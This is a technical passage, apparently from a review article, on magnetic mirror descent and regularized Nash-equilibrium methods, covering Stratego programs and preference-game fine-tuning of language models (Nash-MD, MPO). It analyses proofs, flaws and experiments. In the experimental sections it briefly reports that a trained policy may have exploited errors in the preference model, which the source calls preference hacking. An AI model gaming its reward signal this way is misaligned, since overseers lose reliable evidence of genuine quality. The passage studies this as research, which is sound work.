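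Sokota and colleagues found that lowering the regularization too slowly left the program underdeveloped. Lowering it too quickly brought rapid early gains, but the policy lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. In runs with three seeds, removing either the regularization schedule or the learning-rate schedule materially changed performance. They did not retune the other settings, so a system designed around constant regularization might do better than these runs suggest.

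### One more update during play

Ataraxos also uses magnetic mirror descent to choose its moves. A separate belief network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move from many of these guesses. It does 1,000 such playouts per turn, each 40 moves long, and the value network scores the positions they reach. The program then applies the closed-form update to the current decision:

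π(y) ∝ [ exp( q̂(y) ) ρ(y)^{0.002} π_net(y)^{0.02} ]^{1/0.022}

Here q̂ is the estimated value of a move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and π_net is the move network's policy. This is one magnetic mirror descent update with η = 50 and α = 0.002. It gives 91% of the weight to the network's log-probabilities and 9% to the magnet's. A value advantage of 0.05 multiplies a move's odds by about 10, which is a much larger step than would be safe in training. Sokota and colleagues can take such a large step because the update changes only one decision and uses more accurate value estimates.

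| Method of choosing moves | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without the magnet | 2174 |
| Search without the pull toward the move network | 1733 |
| Search with beliefs based on random play | 2148 |

Without the pull toward the move network, search fits quirks of the network's own play that do not carry over to other opponents, and the program becomes much weaker than with no search. The magnet appears to help too, but the 95% confidence intervals with and without it overlap.

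### Cost and games against people

Training Ataraxos's playing networks took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and training its belief network took four days on four H100s. Sokota and colleagues put the total cost below $8,000. Their estimate for DeepNash relies partly on a DeepNash developer's memory of how long training took.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Regularizing policy | Replaced after each stage | Fixed |
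| Temperature | Constant | Falls during training |
| Search during play | No | Yes |
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Estimated training cost, 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| World Championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. The series lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer received a bonus for every win or draw. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, he knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he could look for its weaknesses from one game to the next.

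Because Ataraxos searches and DeepNash does not, some of the difference between their results could come from search. Tests in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per player, suggest that the training method is strong by itself. Without search, the policy network won 91 games, lost 50 and drew 9 against three of the four top-ranked players, and won all three series. The closest series was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, Ataraxos beat him with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws.

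### Whether the regularizing policy needs to move

Ataraxos reached superhuman strength in Stratego without moving its magnet. This doesn't show that lowering the temperature is better than replacing the regularizing policy, because Ataraxos and DeepNash also differ in their networks, training data, simulators and use of search. For example, Ataraxos trained only on moves with large estimated advantages, which made each iteration about 2.5 times faster and improved learning per game. Sokota and colleagues did not test a version with a moving magnet. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

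Replacing the magnet could in principle remove the bias that a fixed magnet leaves, though at α = 0.002 that bias may be small compared with the networks' errors. Measuring either would require computing an exact best response.

The closest substitute is an opponent who deliberately looks for weaknesses. Niemeijer scored only 15% against Ataraxos, counting draws as half a win. This is good evidence that even an expert cannot easily exploit Ataraxos, but an opponent trained specifically against it could do much better, as one did against PPO in Dark Hex.

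## Nash-MD: a preference game with the reference model as a fixed magnet

Ataraxos could use a magnet that picks pieces at random, but random text would be a poor magnet for a language model. The obvious alternative is the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference training. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos and colleagues made it the fixed magnet of a preference game and proposed an algorithm, Nash-MD, to find the equilibrium. This was the first major use of such a magnet in preference games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), slightly earlier work treated preference learning as a game between two policies, but without the penalty for moving away from a reference model.

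With that penalty, the payoff to a policy π against an opponent π′ is

P_α(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − α KL(π, ρ) + α KL(π′, ρ)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′, and ρ is the reference model. As in R-NaD, each player receives the other's penalty, so the payoffs still sum to one. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, the regularized equilibrium π_α. Later papers, including *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), call it a quantal response equilibrium even though the reference model is not uniform.

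### Why a language model needs a reference model

The equilibrium condition for a fixed magnet implies that, for any two responses y and y′,

π_α(y) / π_α(y′) = [ ρ(y) / ρ(y′) ] exp( [q_α(y) − q_α(y′)] / α )

Two payoffs can differ by at most 1, so the odds between two responses can differ from the reference model's odds by a factor of at most e^{1/α}, which is about 22,000 at α = 0.1.

A factor of 22,000 is far too small to produce fluent text from a uniform magnet. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. Even if every sensible string became 22,000 times as likely as every senseless one, the policy would still produce gibberish almost all the time. A reference model avoids this problem because it already assigns gibberish very little probability.

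The same factor limits how far a policy can exploit errors in the preference model. Munos and colleagues point out that the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those the reference model writes, especially if its training data came from the reference model. If it overrates some strange response, the penalty limits how much more likely that response can become. They also mention that the policy may need to stay close to one known to be safe. However, the protection weakens quickly as α falls, and at α = 0.008, the value in their experiment, the factor is e¹²⁵.

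A reference model can also make the preference game and reward maximization have different solutions, even when scores reproduce every preference exactly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, responses X, Y and Z have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2. Suppose the policy must give X twice the probability of Y. It then gets its highest expected score, 0.73, by giving X two thirds of the time and Y one third. Always giving Z has a lower expected score, 0.69, but Z beats that mixture 50.5% of the time. A strong penalty for leaving a reference model that makes X twice as likely as Y has nearly the same effect as the constraint.

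### The Nash-MD update

Each update begins by mixing the current policy with the reference model:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^{1−β} ρ(y)^β

This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities, with weight β on the reference model. The policy then plays against the mixture instead of against itself. Let q(y; m_t) be the probability that y beats a response drawn from m_t, minus one half. Nash-MD takes a mirror-descent step that starts from the mixture and uses these payoffs:

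π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp( (β/α) q(y; m_t) )

Munos and colleagues prove that every update satisfies

KL(π_α, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1−β) KL(π_α, π_t) + 2(β/α)²

The last term does not shrink unless β does, so they set β = 2/(t+2) at update t, counting from zero. This gives

KL(π_α, π_T) ≤ 8 / ( α² (T+1) )

The bound holds for the last iterate. It does not depend on the starting policy, because β = 1 at the first update, which makes the mixture equal to the reference model.

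### The opponent is the only difference

With β = αη/(1+αη), the magnetic mirror descent update becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^{1−β} ρ(y)^β exp( (β/α) q_t(y) )

The first two factors are the same mixture m_t, and the step size is the same. The only difference is that q_t measures payoffs against the current policy, while Nash-MD measures them against the mixture.

Magnetic mirror descent and Nash-MD barely differ after a single update. In the three-response game with a uniform magnet, α = 0.2 and β = 0.2, one update from the policy (0.765, 0.214, 0.021) gives (0.767, 0.189, 0.044) under magnetic mirror descent and (0.766, 0.191, 0.043) under Nash-MD.

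Playing against the mixture makes the proof simpler. After the mirror-descent step, the payoffs and penalties combine into

(β/α) [ 1/2 − P_α(π_α ≻ m_t) ]

This cannot be positive, because π_α at least breaks even against every opponent in the regularized game. The argument requires the payoffs and the penalties to refer to the same opponent. Magnetic mirror descent measures its payoffs against π_t, so its proof has to bound the error from out-of-date payoffs. That error disappears as the policy converges, but the error term in the Nash-MD bound remains while β stays constant.

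The remaining error is not just a weakness of the proof. If β is constant and the policy stops moving, the update requires

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp( q(y; m)/α )

where m is the mixture of π and ρ. This policy is the best reply to the mixture, including the penalty, but π_α has to be the best reply to itself. In the example above, Nash-MD settles at about (0.384, 0.232, 0.383) instead of the regularized equilibrium (0.372, 0.239, 0.389). The gap is small here, and much smaller than the bound would allow, but removing it requires β to shrink toward zero.

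The guaranteed rates therefore differ greatly. Since π_α at least breaks even against the reference model in the regularized game, KL(π_α, ρ) is at most 1/(2α). Starting from the reference model with α = 0.2 and η = 4α, magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to bring the KL divergence between π_α and the current policy below 0.01 within 38 updates. The Nash-MD theorem guarantees this only after about 20,000 updates. Both guarantees are weak at low temperatures. At α = 0.008, the upper bound on the divergence after 10,000 exact updates is still 4.8 for magnetic mirror descent and 12.5 for Nash-MD.

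Munos and colleagues compare Nash-MD with online mirror descent on the regularized game, and warn that methods of the latter type may oscillate. But their update for online mirror descent is magnetic mirror descent with a different step-size parameter, so its last iterate converges if the steps are small enough. They mention a convergence proof for the same update in multi-turn conversations, where the rate depends on the smallest nonzero probability in the reference model. The bound from Sokota and colleagues doesn't depend on this probability when training starts from the reference model.

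### Mixing one token at a time

The exact mixture is impractical for language models because making its probabilities add up to one requires a sum over all possible responses, and there are far too many. Munos and colleagues instead work one token at a time. They average the two models' log-probabilities for the next token, rescale, sample a token and repeat.

This gives a different distribution. Suppose both models begin with "yes" or "no" equally often. After "yes" they always continue the same way, but after "no" one model gives two possible endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At β = 0.5, the exact mixture begins with "yes" 62.5% of the time, because it favors responses to which the models assign similar probabilities. The token-by-token version begins with "yes" 50% of the time. Munos and colleagues leave the analysis of this difference to future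 work. Zhang, Yu and colleagues note in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that the approximation's theoretical guarantees remain unclear.

The practical algorithm, Nash-MD-PG, makes a second approximation. It samples a response y from the current policy and y′ from the token-by-token mixture, then takes one gradient step in the direction

∇ log π(y) [ P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − α log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) ]

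The exact method would solve for the best new policy before changing the mixture. Nash-MD-PG also sets β independently of α and the learning rate. At β = 0 the policy plays against itself, which is the closest counterpart to magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet. At β = 1 it learns only to beat the reference model.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons. It matched the human choice on about 78% of high-confidence test comparisons, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They trained each policy for 10,000 steps, starting from the same supervised model, which also served as the reference.

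A larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the summaries. The table shows how often it preferred each policy's, based on 2,000 samples per comparison. The margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Weight on the reference model, β | Against the reference model | Against the reward-trained policy | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
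| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (best response) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The policy trained with a small weight on the reference model, β = 0.125, beat every other policy in the study. The policy with β = 1 was trained only to beat the reference model, yet it beat that model less often than any other policy in the table. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to exploit the preference model's outputs against that one opponent, which they call preference hacking. They also trained policies against a moving average of their own past parameters, but these won only 32% to 51% of comparisons with the reward-trained policy.

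The advantage of β = 0.125 over self-play is well outside the margin of error, but it may not come entirely from the mixture. The result at β = 0.25 is much worse than at 0.125 or 0.375, which is hard to explain unless training runs also vary by chance. All the game-based methods used the same settings, which Munos and colleagues say they did not try to optimize. They present the experiment as a demonstration, not as proof that one method is superior.

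The training scores also predicted PaLM 2's judgments poorly. The self-play policy scored 0.741 against the reward-trained policy in the regularized game, but PaLM 2 preferred its summaries only 48.9% of the time. Some of this difference could come from the KL penalties, which were not part of PaLM 2's comparison, and some from errors in the preference model.

### Nash-MD as a baseline

Later papers often use Nash-MD as a baseline. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) first tested Nash-MD on small random games with exact payoffs. With a constant step size, it converged exponentially but leveled off at a higher duality gap, as its stopping point would suggest. Nash-MD-PG converged only at high temperatures.

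EGPO makes a trial update, then repeats the update from the original policy, using payoffs against the trial policy. The EGPO paper also tested online mirror descent, which performed about as well as EGPO at higher temperatures, a result the paper calls surprising. The theorem for magnetic mirror descent explains this, since online mirror descent uses the same update and all three step sizes tested were below the theorem's limit.

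Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety-related prompts, with α = 0.1. They evaluated the results with the same preference model they had used in training.

| Method | Opponent in the update | Best win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | Mixture | 55.2% |
| Nash-MD | Mixture | 72.9% |
| Online mirror descent (the magnetic update) | Current policy | 72.8% |
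| EGPO | Trial policy | 77.4% |

The Nash-MD version in the second row uses a loss function designed to follow the exact update more closely. Its large lead over Nash-MD-PG suggests that the single gradient step was a serious weakness, although the two versions also sampled responses differently. In direct comparisons, Nash-MD beat online mirror descent 51.9% to 53.6% of the time. Each comparison used only 1,000 pairs of responses to 100 prompts, so these results are weak evidence that the mixture is a better opponent.

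Software errors may have affected other comparisons. Zhou and colleagues found that version 0.13.0 of TRL, a widely used training library, sampled from the wrong policy when Nash-MD trained small add-on weights instead of the full model. They fixed the error before running their tests.

Compute is another obstacle. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) left Nash-MD out of their tests on a 4-billion-parameter model because sampling from the mixture was too slow. They estimated that the existing implementation would need about 1,000 GPU-hours for each combination of settings. They did compare Nash-MD with their own method, Nash Prox, in a synthetic preference game, and Nash Prox did better. Nash Prox keeps the fixed reference model and adds a pull toward a moving average of the policy's weights.

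### What a fixed reference model costs

Like magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet, Nash-MD can reach only the regularized equilibrium, however long training runs. For any preference game, the fact that π_α at least breaks even in the regularized game limits what an opponent can still win there:

P(π′ ≻ π_α) ≤ 1/2 + α [ KL(π′, ρ) − KL(π_α, ρ) ]

An opponent can therefore beat π_α more than half the time only if it is farther from the reference model than π_α is. At α = 0.1, an opponent whose KL divergence from the reference model exceeds that of π_α by 1 could win up to 60% of comparisons.

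Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Wang and colleagues argue that the regularized equilibrium fails to capture true human preferences, and Zhang and colleagues object that it guarantees a 50% win rate only when the KL terms are negligible. Tiapkin and colleagues treat the regularized equilibrium as the goal because they want the model to stay close to the reference. The answer depends largely on how reliable the preference model is. If it is accurate everywhere, the penalty rules out responses that people would prefer, but if it is accurate only near the reference model, an opponent that wins by moving far from the reference may be exploiting the preference model's errors.

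Lowering α would reduce the bias but also weaken the protection against those errors. Wang and colleagues instead keep α fixed and replace the reference model during training. They note that Nash-MD could solve each of the resulting regularized games.

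## Magnetic Preference Optimization: the algorithm and what is proved

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), presented by Wang and colleagues at ICLR 2025, uses the same preference game as Nash-MD but replaces the reference model at regular intervals. The goal is a single language model that approaches the Nash equilibrium of the original game, without the bias of a fixed reference and without storing past models. Their theory supports this goal when the policy trains against itself, but in their pseudocode the policy trains against the magnet. With exact updates, this reduces the method to plain mirror descent.

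### The update and the sequence of games

In the theory, both players follow the magnetic mirror descent update through a sequence of regularized games. Each is the regularized game of Nash-MD with the current magnet, π_n, in place of the fixed reference model. Its equilibrium, π_{n+1}, becomes the next magnet. A language model can normally serve as the first magnet because its output layer gives every token a positive probability.

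For each game in the sequence, Wang and colleagues rely on the convergence theorem of Sokota and colleagues, which shows that the KL divergence shrinks by a factor of at least 1+ηα per update. They also restate a bound on the duality gap of the regularized game. This bound shrinks by the square root of that factor, because the gap is roughly proportional to the distance between policies, while KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. At α = 0.2 and η = 0.8, the largest step size the theorem allows, each update cuts the bound on the divergence by about 14% and the bound on the gap by about 7%.

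MPO's latest policy converges exponentially to a regularized equilibrium, while the average policy of plain mirror descent converges to the Nash equilibrium of the original game at a rate of 1/√t. Wang and colleagues describe MPO's rate as much faster, but the rates are for different equilibria, so they don't show that MPO reaches the original equilibrium sooner.

### From one magnet to the next

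Lemma 3.3 of the MPO paper states that every replacement brings the magnet closer to the set of Nash equilibria:

min_{π*} KL(π*, π_{n+1}) < min_{π*} KL(π*, π_n)

The minimum is over all Nash equilibria π*, and the inequality holds unless π_n is already one of them.

The printed proof mistakenly uses the gradient of KL(π_n, π), while the game penalizes KL(π, π_n), so the proof covers a different sequence of games. The two penalties are nearly equal for small changes in the policy but very different for large ones. For example, if π gives zero probability to a response that π_n uses, KL(π, π_n) stays finite but KL(π_n, π) becomes infinite.

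The lemma is still true because it follows directly from the proximal-point inequality derived earlier for magnet replacement. Wang and colleagues prove the same inequality later in their appendix, as a step toward a convergence rate.

Theorem 3.4 states that the magnets converge to a Nash equilibrium. The proof is by contradiction. If the divergence never fell below some positive value b, every magnet would lie in the set of policies whose divergence is between b and its starting value. This set is closed and bounded, and the improvement from a replacement varies continuously with the magnet, so the improvement has a minimum over the set. If that minimum is positive, enough replacements would push the divergence below zero, which is impossible.

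This argument is complete if some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, because the divergence then keeps the magnets away from policies that give any response zero probability. Otherwise the set can include policies that give a useful response zero probability. The update can never bring such a response back, so a magnet could get stuck at a policy that is not an equilibrium, and the proof needs an extra step to rule this out. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, because the minimum improvement depends on the game and on b.

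### More than one equilibrium

The regularized game has a unique Nash equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, but preference games in general need not. Wang and colleagues state that this property holds for two-player constant-sum games. As a counterexample, suppose A and B tie with each other and both beat C 90% of the time. Then every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium policy, and the two players need not choose the same mixture.

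Theorem 3.4 doesn't require a unique equilibrium, since it measures the distance to the nearest one. When there are several, the starting model affects which one the method reaches. In this example A and B always receive the same payoff, so exact updates never change the ratio between them. If the supervised model produces A three times as often as B, the magnets converge to (0.75, 0.25, 0). Near-ties are probably common in language models, for example between paraphrases of the same answer, and MPO would leave the balance between them roughly as supervised training set it.

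### What happens when each game ends early

Reaching an exact solution would take too long in practice, so MPO replaces the magnet after a preset number of updates, T_k. Theorem 3.7 states that the magnets still converge to a Nash equilibrium, but in the proof Wang and colleagues let T_k go to infinity. This removes the error from stopping early and reduces the theorem to Theorem 3.4.

The theorem cannot hold for every finite T_k, because replacing the magnet too often makes the policy spiral outward, as it did in the three-response game. The interval between replacements has to be long enough to prevent this, but the theorem doesn't give a minimum length.

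Theorem F.4, in the appendix, shows that the duality gap of the original game is at most of order 1/√N after N replacements. The proof requires the error from stopping early to shrink as a power of N, so T_k has to grow in proportion to ln N. Abe and colleagues proved essentially the same result for exact payoffs.

However, the rate applies to squared distance, and MPO uses KL divergence. One step of the proof assumes that the solutions of two consecutive regularized games are no farther apart than their magnets. This holds for squared distance but can fail for KL divergence, even in a game with two responses. If A always beats B, solving the regularized game at α = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by e⁵, or about 148. Two magnets that both rarely choose A can be close in KL divergence, yet one may lead to a policy that usually chooses A and the other to one that still rarely does.

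| Result | What converges | Guaranteed rate | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3.2 | The policy, to the regularized equilibrium | Divergence shrinks by a factor of 1+ηα per update | Payoffs against the current policy, η ≤ α/L² |
| Theorem 3.4 | The magnets, to a Nash equilibrium | None | Exact solution of every regularized game |
| Theorem 3.7 | The magnets, to a Nash equilibrium | None | T_k going to infinity |
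| Theorem F.4 | The duality gap of the magnets, to zero | 1/√N after N replacements | Squared distance, T_k growing with ln N |

The linear rate in the paper's abstract therefore applies to a single regularized game. For the original game with KL divergence, the theorems give convergence without a rate. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction in their comparison of algorithms, listing MPO as exponentially fast for the regularized game and only "asymptotically" convergent for the original one.

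### The algorithm line by line

MPO begins with two copies of the supervised model. One is the policy that training changes, and the other is the magnet.

Each iteration takes a batch of prompts. For every prompt, the program samples a response y₁ from the current policy and a response y₂ from the magnet. The preference model then estimates P(y₁ ≻ y₂), the probability that a person would prefer y₁.

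This probability becomes the reward R_t for every token of y₁, not just the last one. The program adds up the rewards from each token onward and subtracts a baseline b:

A_t = Σ_{s=t}^{T} γ^{s−t} R_s − b

Here T is the number of tokens in y₁, and γ is a discount that reduces the weight of later rewards. The advantage A_t determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of token t. The baseline makes the estimates less noisy. Wang and colleagues take it from ReMax, which generates one more response by always choosing the most likely token and uses that response's reward as the baseline.

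If the code follows the pseudocode literally, repeating the reward at every token changes the game. With γ = 1, the value used in the experiment on general capabilities, a 100-token response that wins 40% of comparisons gets a total reward of 40, while a 50-token response that wins 60% gets 30. Both responses have the same baseline, so the update favors the longer one even though people prefer the shorter one.

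The safety experiments used γ = 0.95, which mostly removes the benefit of length. The shorter response then has a return of about 11.1 and the longer one about 8.0. But most tokens of a long response still receive a return close to 20 times the preference probability. Preferences therefore count about 20 times as much, relative to the pull toward the magnet, as they do in the theory, so a temperature of 0.2 acts more like 0.01. Rewarding only the final token, with γ = 1, would give every token the advantage P(y₁ ≻ y₂) − b, as the theory requires.

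### The KL loss

The objective is the same as in magnetic mirror descent, with the average advantage as the payoff. It penalizes KL divergence from the magnet ρ and from π_k, the policy at the start of iteration k. The program can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates each KL divergence by adding up the divergences between the two models' next-token probabilities at each token of a sampled response.

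If the sampled responses come from π, the average of this sum equals the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. The gradient can still be wrong, because the choice of an early token also affects the later divergences in the sum. Implementations of KL losses usually differentiate the sum for a fixed response, which leaves out this effect.

For example, suppose a response starts with "yes" or "no", each with probability 50% under the magnet. After "yes" there is one possible ending, which wins 70% of comparisons against a fixed opponent. After "no" there are two, equally likely under the magnet, which win 90% and 40%. At α = 0.2, the best policy under the exact penalty starts with "no" about 60% of the time. With the token-by-token gradient, training settles at about 69%. The share is higher because the gradient for the first token leaves out the later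 penalty for moving away from the magnet after "no" to favor the better ending.

This resembles the difference between the behavioral form of magnetic mirror descent and R-NaD, whose action values include later penalties. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant, MPO-RT, that subtracts the penalty from the reward instead of adding a KL loss:

R_t = P(y₁ ≻ y₂) − α log( π(y₁)/ρ(y₁) )

"Magnetic Preference Optimization" calls MPO and MPO-RT theoretically equivalent, which is true if each response is a single action and the updates are exact. When a response has many tokens, the two variants treat later penalties differently. Repeating the rewards adds a further difference, because it multiplies both the preference and the penalty in MPO-RT but only the preference in MPO.

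### Gradient steps and replacement

The program then takes m gradient steps on the objective. Wang and colleagues used m = 4 in all their experiments. The first step starts at π = π_k, where the gradient of KL(π, π_k) is zero, so the penalty for leaving π_k has no effect until the second step.

Four steps will usually stop well short of the exact maximum. Zhou and colleagues criticize this kind of nested optimization in general, because the error in each approximate solution carries over to the next and the theory ignores it. The convergence theorem used for MPO assumes exact updates, so it doesn't cover these errors.

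After T_k iterations, the current policy becomes the new magnet. The paper gives the step size as η = 1 − k/T_k, which falls from about 1 to 0, so the policy changes less as a replacement approaches. The pseudocode counts k from the start of training, which would make η negative after the first replacement, and the objective would then reward moving away from the current policy. So the schedule presumably restarts with each new magnet. At α = 0.2, η slightly exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.8 in the first steps, but this matters less than the choice of opponent.

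### The frozen opponent

The convergence theorem requires payoffs against the current policy, which changes after every update. The pseudocode instead samples y₂ from the magnet, so the opponent stays the same for T_k iterations. This appears deliberate, because Wang and colleagues also sample y₂ from the magnet in their update equation and training objective, and they state that they replace the opponent and the reference policy together.

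The following derivation is based on the printed pseudocode, with exact updates and the preference counted once per response. Let q(y; ρ) be the probability that y beats a response from the magnet ρ, minus one half. The closed-form update becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [ π_t(y) ρ(y)^{αη} exp( η q(y; ρ) ) ]^{1/(1+αη)}

The policy starts equal to ρ. Suppose that after t updates it has the form

π_t(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp( s_t q(y; ρ) )

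with s_0 = 0. Substituting this into the update gives a policy of the same form, with

s_{t+1} = (s_t + η)/(1 + αη)

Subtracting α times each side from one gives

1 − α s_{t+1} = (1 − α s_t)/(1 + αη)

After k updates, the policy is therefore

π_k(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp( c_k q(y; ρ)/α ), where c_k = 1 − (1+αη)^{−k}

This is exactly one plain mirror descent step from the old magnet, with step size c_k/α. As k grows, c_k approaches 1 and the policy approaches ρ(y) exp(q(y; ρ)/α), the best reply to the magnet when the penalty is included. The regularized equilibrium satisfies a similar equation, but with payoffs against itself instead of against ρ.

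The result still holds when the step size changes over time, because each update multiplies 1 − α s_t by 1/(1+αη), where η is the step size for that update. With α = 0.2 and η falling from 1 toward 0, c reaches 0.64 after 10 updates and 0.99 after 50.

The sequence of magnets is therefore a run of plain mirror descent. In a cyclic game whose equilibrium uses every response, each replacement moves the magnet farther from equilibrium, whatever the temperature, step size or interval. In the three-response game at α = 0.2, long intervals give this mirror descent a step size of 5, so the magnets repeat the outward spiral described in the background section.

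This also contradicts Lemma 3.6, in which Wang and colleagues apply the exponential rate to the update with the frozen opponent. In the same example, the policy converges exponentially within each interval, but to a point other than the regularized equilibrium. With the uniform magnet, the KL divergence between the two is about 0.014, and more updates cannot remove it.

### When the fault would go unnoticed

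A frozen opponent does little harm if preferences follow a single set of scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model behind reward training, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The highest-scoring response then does best against every opponent, so the policy's odds of choosing it over any other response rise at each replacement. Plain mirror descent converges to that response for any step size. A method that would fail on cyclic preferences could therefore still succeed in a test where preferences are close to a ranking.

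Comparing each new model with the previous one would not reveal the fault either. Training against a frozen opponent rewards the policy for beating the magnet, so each new magnet wins more than half its comparisons with the old one unless the policy has stopped changing. The exact regularized equilibrium also beats its magnet, but by less. In the three-response game, the first replacement magnet wins 51.5% of comparisons with the uniform policy when it is trained against the frozen opponent, and 50.9% when it is the exact solution. The frozen version scores slightly better even though it is moving away from equilibrium. Training an opponent to beat the new model would reveal the difference, since the best response wins 54.4% against the frozen version's policy and 52.7% against the regularized equilibrium.

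Training with a neural network may not follow the derivation closely. A few noisy gradient steps may move the policy only a small part of the way to the best reply, and a run with few replacements has little time to drift outward. These conditions could make the fault less visible, but the update still wouldn't be magnetic mirror descent.

### Sampling from the current policy

Wang and colleagues say they use the magnet as the opponent to save memory. Updating two separate players would require more models, while this design keeps only one model besides the policy. But using the current policy as the opponent would require no additional model, because it is already in memory.

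The fix is to sample y₂ from the current policy at the start of each iteration and keep the magnet fixed until the next replacement. If updates are exact and the preference is counted once per response, the inner loop is then magnetic mirror descent, and the exponential rate applies for η ≤ 4α. If the code keeps the repeated rewards with γ = 0.95, payoffs can be about 20 times as large, and the theorem's upper limit on η at α = 0.2 falls from 0.8 to about 0.002. The magnet must also be replaced infrequently enough for successive magnets to move inward.

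The frozen opponent does have one practical advantage, which is that the program can generate all of its responses in advance. With the repair, the program has to generate new opponent responses as the policy changes, but it can also learn from both responses in each pair. Tiapkin and colleagues do this in their self-play method. They sample y and y′ from the current policy, and for each pair they take a gradient step in the direction

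[ ∇ log π(y) − ∇ log π(y′) ] [ p − 1/2 − α log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) + α log( π(y′)/ρ(y′) ) ]

where p is 1 if y wins the comparison and 0 if it loses. If y wins, the preference term raises its probability relative to y′, while the logarithms pull both responses back toward their balance under ρ. They also limit the size of the second bracket to keep rare responses from producing extreme updates.

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that this method's last iterate converges to the regularized equilibrium for a class of parameterized policies, not just tables of probabilities. The proof requires the regularization to be strong enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to changes in its parameters. With sampled comparisons, the batches also have to grow during training, because the best response changes whenever the policy does. Adding a term that pulls the policy toward a recent one, as in Nash Prox,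 removes the condition on regularization strength, though the target is still the regularized equilibrium.

Sampling both responses from the current policy is also standard in Iterative Nash Preference Optimization (INPO), which keeps its reference model fixed. The INPO pseudocode in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* samples each pair from the latest policy and obtains a preference label before every update. Replacing INPO's reference model at long intervals would give something close to the repaired form of MPO.

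Which version the MPO experiments used is less clear. Zhou and colleagues tested MPO in 2025 with an unpublished codebase obtained from its developers, which they changed slightly to support general preferences. They do not describe how that code chooses the opponent. If it follows the published pseudocode, the convergence theorems do not apply to the trained models, and the measurements are the only evidence of any improvement.

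## Magnetic Preference Optimization: the experiments

Wang and colleagues used MPO to fine-tune a small model for safety and a larger one for general ability, and both improved. But they didn't measure the exploitability of either language model, so the results don't show whether MPO brought the models closer to a Nash equilibrium.

### Three rounds of safety training

For the safety experiment, Wang and colleagues started with Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and first trained it to follow instructions. They used a second Gemma model, trained on public datasets of compared responses, as the preference model. On RewardBench, which measures how often such a model picks the better of two responses, it scored 81.4% on safety but only 42.3% on difficult chat questions, which is worse than guessing.

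The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, and from the harmlessness part of an Anthropic dataset (HH-Harmless). Wang and colleagues divided them equally among three rounds of self-play with α = 0.2, replacing both the magnet and the opponent after each round. They also trained a model on the same number of prompts without self-play. They don't describe this version in detail, but the starting model presumably remained both opponent and magnet.

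A cost model that took no part in training rated how harmful each model's responses were (lower scores are safer). GPT-4o, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared each model's answers with the starting model's on questions from eight safety categories.

| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o: better than start | Worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – | – | – |
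| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| No self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

The percentages match whole numbers out of 83, so GPT-4o probably judged only 83 questions. If so, the increase from 69.9% to 79.5% in the last round is a difference of only eight questions. The overall improvement is still far too large to be noise, and both evaluations show it.

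Training without self-play did much worse than three rounds of self-play. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it reached about the same cost as the first round alone, which used a third as many prompts. GPT-4o judged more than half of the comparisons to be ties. Of the rest, the model trained without self-play won about 66%, close to the 70% for the first round.

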